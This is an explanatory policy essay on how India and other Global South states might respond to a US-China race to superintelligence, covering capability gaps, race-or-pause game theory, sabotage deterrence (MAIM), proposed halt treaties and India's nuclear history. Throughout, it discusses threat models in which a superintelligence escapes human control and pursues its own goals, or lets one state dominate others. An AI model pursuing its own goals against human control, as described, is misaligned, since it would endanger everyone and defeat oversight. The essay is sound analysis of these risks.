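# How India and the Global South Might Respond to a US-China Race to Superintelligence

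## The race to superintelligence and the countries outside it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers do not agree on whether any such system exists, or on when one might. American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. If either country reached superintelligence well before anyone else, every other state would have to live with what that country did next. India is the most populous of those other states. It has tied much of its technology policy to Washington, it shares a disputed border with China, and its AI industry trails those of both countries. The developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, a loose political grouping called the Global South, mostly have fewer resources than India.

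### How a small lead could become a decisive one

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this prospect a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. This requires much more than being the strongest country. The United States has been the strongest country for decades and still cannot dictate to Russia or China, because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The holder of a decisive advantage would need a way to overcome that deterrent.

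*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning of people who expect superintelligence. The speed of AI progress now depends on how many able researchers a company employs and how many chips they can use. They expect that AI systems will at some point do most of the research themselves. A company could then add researchers by running more copies of a program, up to the limit of its hardware, and the systems could help with that limit by designing faster chips. Each generation of systems would build a better successor. This loop is commonly called an intelligence explosion, the term used in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody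 agrees to slow down.

A made-up case shows why a small lead would matter under those conditions. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI systems take over the research, and its pace of progress then rises tenfold. When the follower reaches the same threshold six months later, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability is ten times larger than it was. Much therefore depends on what the leader could do in those six months.

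Amadori and colleagues collect from earlier work the main capabilities that believers expect superintelligence to give the country that leads: missile defences good enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, cyberattacks that disable its means of retaliation, large coordinated drone swarms, new biological weapons, and automated industry that multiplies production of everything else. The economic and military leads would reinforce each other, since automated factories could make interceptors as well as cars. The leader could then order every other AI programme to stop, and use force if anyone refused, so that nobody could catch up.

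Each step in this argument has its critics. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others point out that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production, which take time however intelligent the designer is. Rivals can also learn from the leader's advances. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draw on released American models, published techniques and smuggled chips. This is decent evidence against a runaway lead as long as companies keep selling their best models to the public. It is weaker evidence if the leader keeps its best systems to itself, because followers would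 then have much less to copy.

The argument also depends on the winner being able to control its superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest danger of a race, worse than losing the race or starting a war over it, because a superintelligence pursuing its own goals could threaten everyone's survival. Staying out of the race would not protect a country from that outcome.

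A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues also cite, estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters have since moved their dates closer. Formal models of the race address how a state should act as a rival nears a decisive lead, and their answers depend heavily on how fast the final stage of the race is assumed to go.

### Whether the two powers are racing

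American officials talk openly about a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a competent human. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts.

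Rendall and colleagues argue that so far only the US government appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. At least in public, China neither talks nor acts as though it is trying to get there first. Neither government has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early work on nuclear weapons. The US has even relaxed its export controls to let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it believed that the winner takes everything. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which has its own reasons to want light regulation.

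Indian writers mostly take the race as given. Anirudh Suri's *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, describes the US and China as locked in an AI arms race. *Under Xi and Trump, the US-China tech race is heating up*, an Indian Express article by a defence and technology adviser, describes them the same way. Evidence about China also supports this view, since Amadori and colleagues name Alibaba, along with Meta, among the established companies that explicitly aim at superintelligence.

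Part of this disagreement is over the word "race". Suri means faster development and wider adoption, commercial as well as military, and nobody seriously doubts that the two countries compete for that. Rendall and colleagues make a narrower claim about superintelligence and about what governments say they want, and on that claim they have the better evidence. Alibaba's ambitions are those of a company, not the government, and DW describes a Chinese industry that turned to dozens of open models that are merely "good enough" after American curbs cut off the best chips. But all of this evidence is public conduct, which could look the same if China had a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also grant that China may start racing if it comes to believe that America already is. The two governments opened a dialogue on superintelligence in 2026, which does not quite fit either account.

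For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could safely slow down, and found nobody with a clear answer. Qian concludes that the fear of losing no longer tracks the measured lead. This may matter more to countries outside the race than China's intentions do. A state that cannot say when it is safely ahead has no obvious point at which to stop, and a company could reach a commanding position without any government having planned it.

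### How far apart the countries are

In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, according to the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Indian commentators quote this figure more than any other. The Indian Express takes it to mean that the technology gap has closed, and that India has lost the room for manoeuvre the gap once gave it.

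The figure does not support so strong a conclusion. Fortune (2026) traces it to a 39-point lead for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 over the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 on Arena, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena scores work like chess ratings, and on the usual scale a 39-point lead means that the American model would win about 56 votes in every 100. In May 2023 the gap was over 300 points, or roughly 85 votes in 100, so China has gained a lot of ground. But the zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so expressing the gap as a percentage of the score means little. Voters also reward pleasant answers to everyday questions and seldom test whether a model can do a week of hard engineering.

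On harder tests, Chinese models trail American ones by months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in the spring. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months, and adds that the gap may be widening because American firms already use AI to speed up work on their next models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an American one from the previous December.

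Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's text ranking at 40 per cent lower cost. Axios reported the news under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within days, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to between 28 and 29. On 41 tasks that ask a model to exploit real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on about 20. The testers call their results preliminary, and they cover only cyber skills, but they show that a model can place high in a popularity ranking and still be well short of the frontier on a skill that matters militarily.

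Later figures still disagree. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported a much wider one. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of the Chinese models' drop is an artefact of a recent change in the firm's method. Tom's Hardware also cites a gap of six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI for slightly older models, and an estimate that it could grow to nine. It blames tighter American rules on renting data centres in Asia and better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Six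 to nine months is the most defensible estimate for the end of 2026, though the next release could change it.

The gap in resources is far larger. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power, or compute, at roughly 16 times China's. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*. Counting Chinese state funds would make the ratio smaller than 23 to one. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this helps little while advanced chips are the limiting resource.

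India's main public AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about $1.2 to $1.3 billion) over five years. Suri reports that by early 2025 the government had arranged for 10,000 of the processors that train and run AI models, but he thinks it has neglected talent, data and research. Sarvam, one of the country's better-funded AI start-ups, had to train on synthetic data because it could not find enough good Indian material. The share of India's AI researchers who stayed in the country rose from almost none in 2019 to almost a fifth by 2022.

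The Indian Express criticises New Delhi by comparing the Mission's budget to what a single American AI company spends in six months, but the comparison understates the gap. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports from the filing that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. That is about seven times what India has set aside for five years, and at that rate the whole Indian budget would last less than four weeks. These figures leave out private Indian spending, and a government programme has other aims than building one family of models, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

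Other developing countries face the same gap. Brazil's government published a plan in 2024 to invest about 23 billion reais, then some $4 billion, in AI by 2028, which is less than half of Anthropic's computing bill for those six months. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk's report on the Stanford index. India, Brazil, Nigeria and every other country therefore have at most about 540 each, and counting buildings overstates the AI capacity of countries whose data centres hold few AI chips.

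### What a weaker state can do

"Global South" is a political label with no fixed membership, and it covers states with very different means. The United Arab Emirates has capital and cheap energy, and Suri lists it with Japan, France and Germany among the countries trying to compete in AI. Many African states have neither the money nor the electricity to try. Their interests also differ. Suri recommends that India design a visa policy to draw scientists from South Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and says openly that India would benefit from those countries' brain drain. Countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh would lose scientists they need.

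A middle power is a state with real influence that cannot match the United States or China. India and Brazil are middle powers in the Global South, while Japan and Canada are middle powers outside it. A small, poor country such as Malawi belongs to the Global South but is not a middle power. The distinction matters because most of the options below require a country to have something to bargain with.

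A weaker state can side with the leader, accepting some dependence in return for technology and protection. India has partly done this through the TRUST initiative, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump launched in February 2025. The two countries work together on semiconductors, AI and critical minerals under the initiative, which includes a roadmap for speeding the spread of American AI in India.

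It can also balance, or join others to hold a stronger power in check. The Quad, a security dialogue of India, the United States, Japan and Australia, grew out of shared unease about Chinese dominance in Asia. But the United States leads in AI, and balancing against it would mean working with China. India and China dispute their 3,488-kilometre border, so this option is close to unusable for India. Other countries in the Global South have no such dispute with China.

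Hedging means keeping useful ties with both sides, so that no single outcome is ruinous. When American tariffs on Indian goods reached 50 per cent over purchases of Russian oil, Modi flew to a summit in Tianjin and met Xi Jinping. A few months later, in February 2026, India signed an interim trade agreement with Washington that cut the tariff to 18 per cent. Indian diplomats call this multi-alignment, which means working with rival powers on different matters without a binding alliance with any. It works best when the two powers are close to equal and both want to work with India, so it matters which estimate of the gap between them one accepts, the 2.7 per cent or the nine months. The Indian Express says that an understanding between Washington and Beijing would hurt India more than their rivalry does.

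A state may instead pursue sovereign AI, meaning AI that it can build, run and control without another state's permission. The IndiaAI Mission is an attempt at this. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and adapt, offer a cheaper way to get part of this independence. When CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it downloaded the model and ran it on rented Nvidia processors. Any government with similar hardware could do the same and have a model that no one else could switch off, but it would still need foreign chips and depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

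Weak states can pool what they have. In 1961 India, Egypt, Yugoslavia and others founded the Non-Aligned Movement so that countries outside the American and Soviet blocs could speak together. It gave its members a louder voice in the United Nations but very little shared technology or military strength. Countries that all lack advanced chips would not gain any just by forming a similar group.

Last, they can seek common rules that also bind powerful countries. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, the ambassador of Malta, a country of some 300,000 people, asked the United Nations to treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Only a few rich countries could then hope to mine it. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea included that principle, but the United States, which had the technology to mine the seabed, declined to sign.

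## What models predict if one state nears a decisive lead

The value of these options depends on how the last stage of a race would go. Nobody has seen one, so researchers use scenarios, game theory and draft treaties, all of which rest on assumptions. Most of this work is about Washington and Beijing, so readers must infer much of what it implies for a country that cannot win.

### Three endings and a wager

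Another paper by Amadori and colleagues, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), is more useful than most scenario papers for understanding countries outside the race. They assume that no international arrangement stops anyone from building dangerous AI, and they focus on an intelligence explosion. In their scenario, once the explosion begins, a country's position depends only on how good its best system is at AI research. Superpowers that understand this would back a race with state money and state security.

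The race ends in one of three ways. The winner may keep control of its AI and dominate everyone else permanently. It may lose control, in which case humanity dies out or permanently loses the power to decide its own future. Or a rival that sees defeat coming may attack the leader's programme while it still can, starting a war between major powers. This war is more likely if progress is predictable or the leader's programme is easy to observe, because the laggard will at some point know that waiting means total defeat. If the leader hides its programme well, the laggard may not notice when it reaches that point. Arms control usually relies on openness to reassure rivals, but in this scenario openness makes war more likely.

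Middle powers can do little if one state nears a decisive lead. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control critical steps in the AI supply chain and could slow a superpower down by refusing to sell, but the superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a few years. India and Brazil control no comparable step. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but a superpower might well not believe the threat, because the middle power would struggle to define what would trigger it and would have no milder version to try first.

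The remaining strategy is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, which *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the patron has to finish first, avoid a devastating war, keep control of its AI, and then respect its ally's sovereignty although nothing forces it to. As an illustration with invented and fairly generous odds, if the chances of these are 60, 80, 85 and 70 per cent in turn, the wager succeeds about 29 per cent of the time.

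But that number makes the wager look worse than it is, because neutral countries would not escape a superpower war or an uncontrolled superintelligence either. Taking a side mainly affects how the winner would treat the country. It might be treated better if its patron wins, and would be treated worse if the other side does. For Brazil, antagonising the other side is a real risk. India disputes a border with China and could expect little from a Chinese victory either way, so it has less to lose by siding with Washington. The paper makes a stronger argument about enforcement, since an ally would have no recourse if a patron with superintelligence broke its promises.

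If AI progress stalls before machines take over AI research, Amadori and colleagues think middle powers would still be vulnerable, though they do not forecast this case in detail. A country that hands large parts of its economy to American or Chinese AI companies would lose diplomatic leverage. India earns much of its export income from software and business services, which are among the easier kinds of work to automate. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, which would frustrate governments that seek freedom of action. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND study, models how even a temporary lead could turn into lasting economic dominance.

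Leicht and Ball (2026) are more hopeful in *The Race Worth Winning*. They think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. This is a good strategy if AI progress is slow enough for adoption to matter. If superintelligence comes quickly, a country that has built its administration on American or Chinese models will have even less to bargain with than before. Governments have to choose a policy without knowing how fast AI will progress.

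### When stopping pays

The scenario paper takes it for granted that the superpowers keep going. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a self-interested state would do better to stop. Their paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. In their model two states each make one choice, to race or to pause, and four quantities determine which is better:

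- The capability gap (Δ) is the front-runner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is relative to the value of a safe victory, which counts as 1. A C of 3 means that the catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) blurs the effect of the gap. When it is low, even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

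A state that pauses develops its AI with perfect safety (s = 1). A state that races goes faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe (s = 0.85). The authors base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, though getting from those surveys to exactly 15 per cent took some judgement. With s for the state's own safety level and s′ for its rival's, the expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

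Setting the payoffs of racing and pausing equal gives the condition for a pause. If its rival is also pausing, a state should pause when:

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × P(rival wins) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

Here B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, the head start a racer gets over a rival that pauses. P(rival wins) is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

Take two evenly matched states with W at 1, σ at 0.1 and C at 3. Each wins half the time if they make the same choice. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff is only 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. By pausing as well, it would get 0.50. The full set of payoffs for one state looks like this:

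| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, though both states prefer the mutual pause. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust, since the outcome depends on whether each state believes the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that seem to justify an American race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating.

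The outcome changes with C. Below about 1.6, each of these states races whatever the other does, even though both might end up worse off, which the paper calls Preemption. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, and the result is Safe Harmony. A large gap can also lead to Subversion. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the front-runner does best to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

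A less complete victory makes restraint easier. If the loser would keep 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the two thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2. A credible promise to share the gains or to leave other states alone could therefore make a pause more likely. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies W = 1, the value that makes a pause hardest.

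Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly believe that losing control would do great harm. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and polls of Americans. These sources show growing concern among researchers and the American public. They are weaker evidence of what the people who would decide on a race think, and almost no evidence of opinion in Asia or Africa.

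The paper's model covers only the two racing states. The following illustration, which is not in the paper, adds a third state with almost no chance of winning. Its payoff is 1 − W after any safe victory and −C after a catastrophe. With W at 1 and C at 3, it gets 0 if both superpowers pause and −0.45 if both race. It prefers a mutual pause whenever C is above zero, while the evenly matched superpowers prefer one only if C is at least 1.6. An outsider therefore has good reason to lobby for a pause even when C is too low for either racer to want one.

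In the model, two states that pause still develop superintelligence, and one of them still wins. The pause would protect the third state from catastrophe, but the winner could still dominate it.

An outsider may also care who wins. Suppose that India values a safe American victory at 0.4 and a Chinese one at 0, that C is 1, and that China is certain to race. India's payoff is then −0.05 if the United States pauses and 0.02 if it races, so India would prefer that the United States race too. If C is above about 3.5, India would prefer that the United States pause. A mutual pause is worth 0.2 to India when C is 1, far more than either of those outcomes. India can therefore favour a joint halt and still oppose a unilateral American one. Entering the race itself would probably make matters worse for India, since Roussel and colleagues expect additional racers to leave less room for a pause.

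### Deterrence by sabotage

If a superpower will not stop pursuing superintelligence voluntarily, its rivals might force it to. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a strategy on this possibility, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that believed a rival was about to achieve superintelligence would disable the rival's project through covert sabotage, cyberattack or, at the extreme, physical attack. If both sides expected this, neither would make the attempt.

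Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the main objections to MAIM. They argue that it aims to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The state threatening sabotage therefore does not have to survive a first strike, and its threat can deter even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. They believe MAIM is feasible because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and because security at most AI companies is poor.

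One objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also finds that the proposal in its current form fails the standard conditions for stable deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific trigger, fully autonomous AI research in which machines design their successors. They add that deterrence has often worked with vague lines. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them.

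David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, worries that the final stage could take days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds to leave a wider safety margin. Neither side has direct evidence of how fast AI would progress, because no company has fully automated its research.

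A RAND team led by Iskander Rehman objects that a determined state has nothing to lose by continuing, because it would lose its programme either by stopping or through sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM may fail to stop such a state, but they think it would still help because the state would have to spend heavily on defences and would reveal its intentions by doing so. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became well protected against sabotage and cyberattack, the only threat left would be a missile strike. That seems to me the plan's most serious weakness, since the better each side protects its projects, the more violent the remaining ways to stop them become.

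Few states could take part in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A country would need spies who can follow a secret research programme, the skills to disrupt it, and enough military strength to survive retaliation. The United States and China qualify. Russia probably does too, although Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia do not qualify. India has nuclear weapons, but they don't provide the smaller steps that MAIM relies on before any large one.

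Countries outside the race might benefit from the delay MAIM would cause without having to do anything, but they could also become battlegrounds. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that the strikes could extend to computing and energy infrastructure, so a superpower's data centres in a developing country could become targets. MAIM could also be enforced against these countries' own AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which a strong country used force to limit what a weaker one could build. Any middle power that made real progress on sovereign AI might reasonably wonder whether it would be targeted too.

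Michael Mazarr, whose account of deterrence MIRI used to assess MAIM, suggests a less coercive approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, in which the two powers rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. That would suit third countries better, but it requires trust, which the MAIM proposal is meant to work without.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty proposed by MIRI, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. The paper argues that a halt has to be global. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both stopped and nobody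 else did, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. India and the Gulf states therefore matter mainly as places where someone might break the rules.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. States with significant power or specific leverage over AI could join later, but the proposal limits how many parties have a say in changes so that the rules can adapt quickly. India's population and economy might make it powerful enough for a seat, but most of the Global South would have no strong claim on either ground.

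The draft's central limit would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations used in training. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover models that were already ordinary by late 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips. The draft would also outlaw certain kinds of AI research.

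These rules would affect India immediately. If the government's 10,000 AI processors were all H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would reach the monitored level in about 40 minutes and the banned level in three days. India would have to open its whole public AI programme to inspectors from a body it did not control, and give up trying to train a large model of its own.

In return, a country could keep using existing AI. The draft mentions security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for approved purposes, but gives little detail on how much access countries would get or who would decide. States that refused could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and ultimately have their AI projects disrupted. The largest benefit would be protection from superintelligence, which every country would share whether or not it had a vote.

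India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it divided the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not, and it could object to an AI agreement with two founding members on the same grounds. The comparison is only partly fair, because the ban on new training would also bind Washington and Beijing, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks. But existing models would remain in use, so the United States and China would keep the best systems, while India could not legally match what DeepSeek did in January 2025.

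Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They think the plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it at the time of writing. But they also think better algorithms could undermine it by letting developers do more each year with the same amount of computing.

### A coalition without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, from the same team as the scenario paper, proposes that middle powers sign a binding agreement, initially without the US or China, and pressure the two superpowers into joining. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a superpower continued dangerous research, members would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation.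 In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, on the theory that the research amounts to an imminent armed attack.

All members would impose each penalty together, according to thresholds set in advance. This is meant to stop a superpower from targeting members one at a time, since they would share the burden of retaliation. The penalties would not start until the signatories represented at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Until then, a government could sign without having to confront anyone.

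India could ask for a lot in exchange for signing the agreement, because its membership would make the agreement much easier to activate. The European Union and India together now have roughly 21 per cent of the world's output and 23 per cent of its people, enough to activate it by themselves. Without India, the EU would need about six other large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, to reach the population threshold.

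India might not sign the agreement, which would immediately cut Indian companies off from most American and Chinese AI services. India's interim trade deal with Washington suggests a limited appetite for a trade war, and few other Indian interests would gain in the short run. A coalition also needs to be able to hurt the superpowers. Most of that leverage belongs to the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and three of these four depend on the United States for their defence. Without them, India and the EU could meet the threshold and still have too little leverage.

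If enough countries did join, the proposal predicts that membership would become increasingly attractive, until each superpower would rather join than face a coalition that includes its rival. The team concedes that a superpower which thinks superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and that even complete isolation might then fail. The plan could therefore work only if the coalition formed early, while the danger still looked remote to most governments.

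### Whether weaker states would see it coming

All of these plans require someone outside the leading programme to recognise a decisive lead before it is complete, which would be hard for weaker states. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ even for products that anyone can examine, and a company's unreleased systems would be much harder to judge.

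Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that intelligence agencies will notice if a rival nears a decisive lead, because spying on a rival's technology is part of their job. This is plausible for the American and Chinese agencies. Most governments in the Global South have no comparable agencies and would depend on what Washington or Beijing chose to tell them. Either might have reasons to exaggerate its rival's progress and hide its own. Espionage could also become harder as a laboratory nears superintelligence. A reader's comment on the online essay *The three filters why almost every plan to survive ASI fails* suggests that such a laboratory would use its own AI to guard its secrets.

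A government might also see the evidence and not believe it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 90 prohibitions on how people use AI, 24 on what an AI system can do, and 13 on outcomes. India was one of the few jurisdictions with prohibitions in the areas with the most severe potential harm, but close to three quarters of the provisions on loss of control came from the United Arab Emirates.

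This suggests, but does not prove, that most middle powers do not yet treat superintelligence as a threat to their security. A country with no frontier laboratory has little reason to ban dangerous capabilities at home and would express its concern through diplomacy instead. India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia did sign the Bletchley declaration, but signing required no sacrifice, whereas the coalition would ask them to give up trade. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting...*, which advises these countries on keeping some leverage, describes alerting them to superintelligence as the point behind all its other recommendations.

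A sceptical official in New Delhi would also have reason to be cautious about this literature, because its authors overlap and many have a cause. Leonard Dung co-wrote the moratorium model, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper with Rendall. Two of Roussel's co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and MIRI also wants a halt. Their arguments may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven unconnected teams would be. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts from independent experts that put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033. A government that waits for those forecasts to come true will have little time to organise a coalition of dozens of states.

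## India's exclusion from the nuclear order

Indian writers who distrust AI rules made in Washington and Beijing often cite their country's nuclear history. In June 2026, when the United States cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, a director at the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, wrote in the Deccan Herald that India had experienced this before, after its 1974 nuclear test. In *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India*, the foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan writes that the same history gives India good reason to fear discriminatory technology controls.

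These writers conclude from India's exclusion that rules made by the leading powers become more restrictive toward latecomers, and that a country which builds the technology at home eventually gains admission. The record supports the first lesson better than the second.

### A treaty with a cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Article IX, in the UN disarmament office UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so, China only in October 1964. India had reactors and capable physicists but no bomb. If it tested one later, the treaty would still count it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many weapons it built.

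The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states promised not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other members promised never to acquire any, and to open all their peaceful nuclear work to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, all members kept the right to civilian nuclear power and promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. Any amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so a country that missed the cutoff date has no realistic way to become a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

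India's delegates attacked the treaty as discriminatory. The negotiators wanted to let only the five nuclear-weapon states carry out "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers of the time hoped to use for jobs such as mining. The Americans offered to sell the service to other countries, and the Indian delegate M. A. Husain called this "atomic apartheid".

In private, Husain was less sure of his case. His top-secret note of April 1968, *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), listed India's four public objections: the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no firm link to disarmament, would hamper civilian nuclear work, and imposed inspections only on countries without the bomb. He told his government that the first objection was "purely tactical", because the treaty was about the spread of weapons to new countries and most governments knew it. He also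 thought India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions made no scientific sense.

Nine days later P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, drafted the delegation's orders, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar 1968). The delegates were to vote for any amendment that strengthened disarmament, then explain that it did not go far enough for India to sign. Haksar added that it was safe to predict that no amendment would go far enough.

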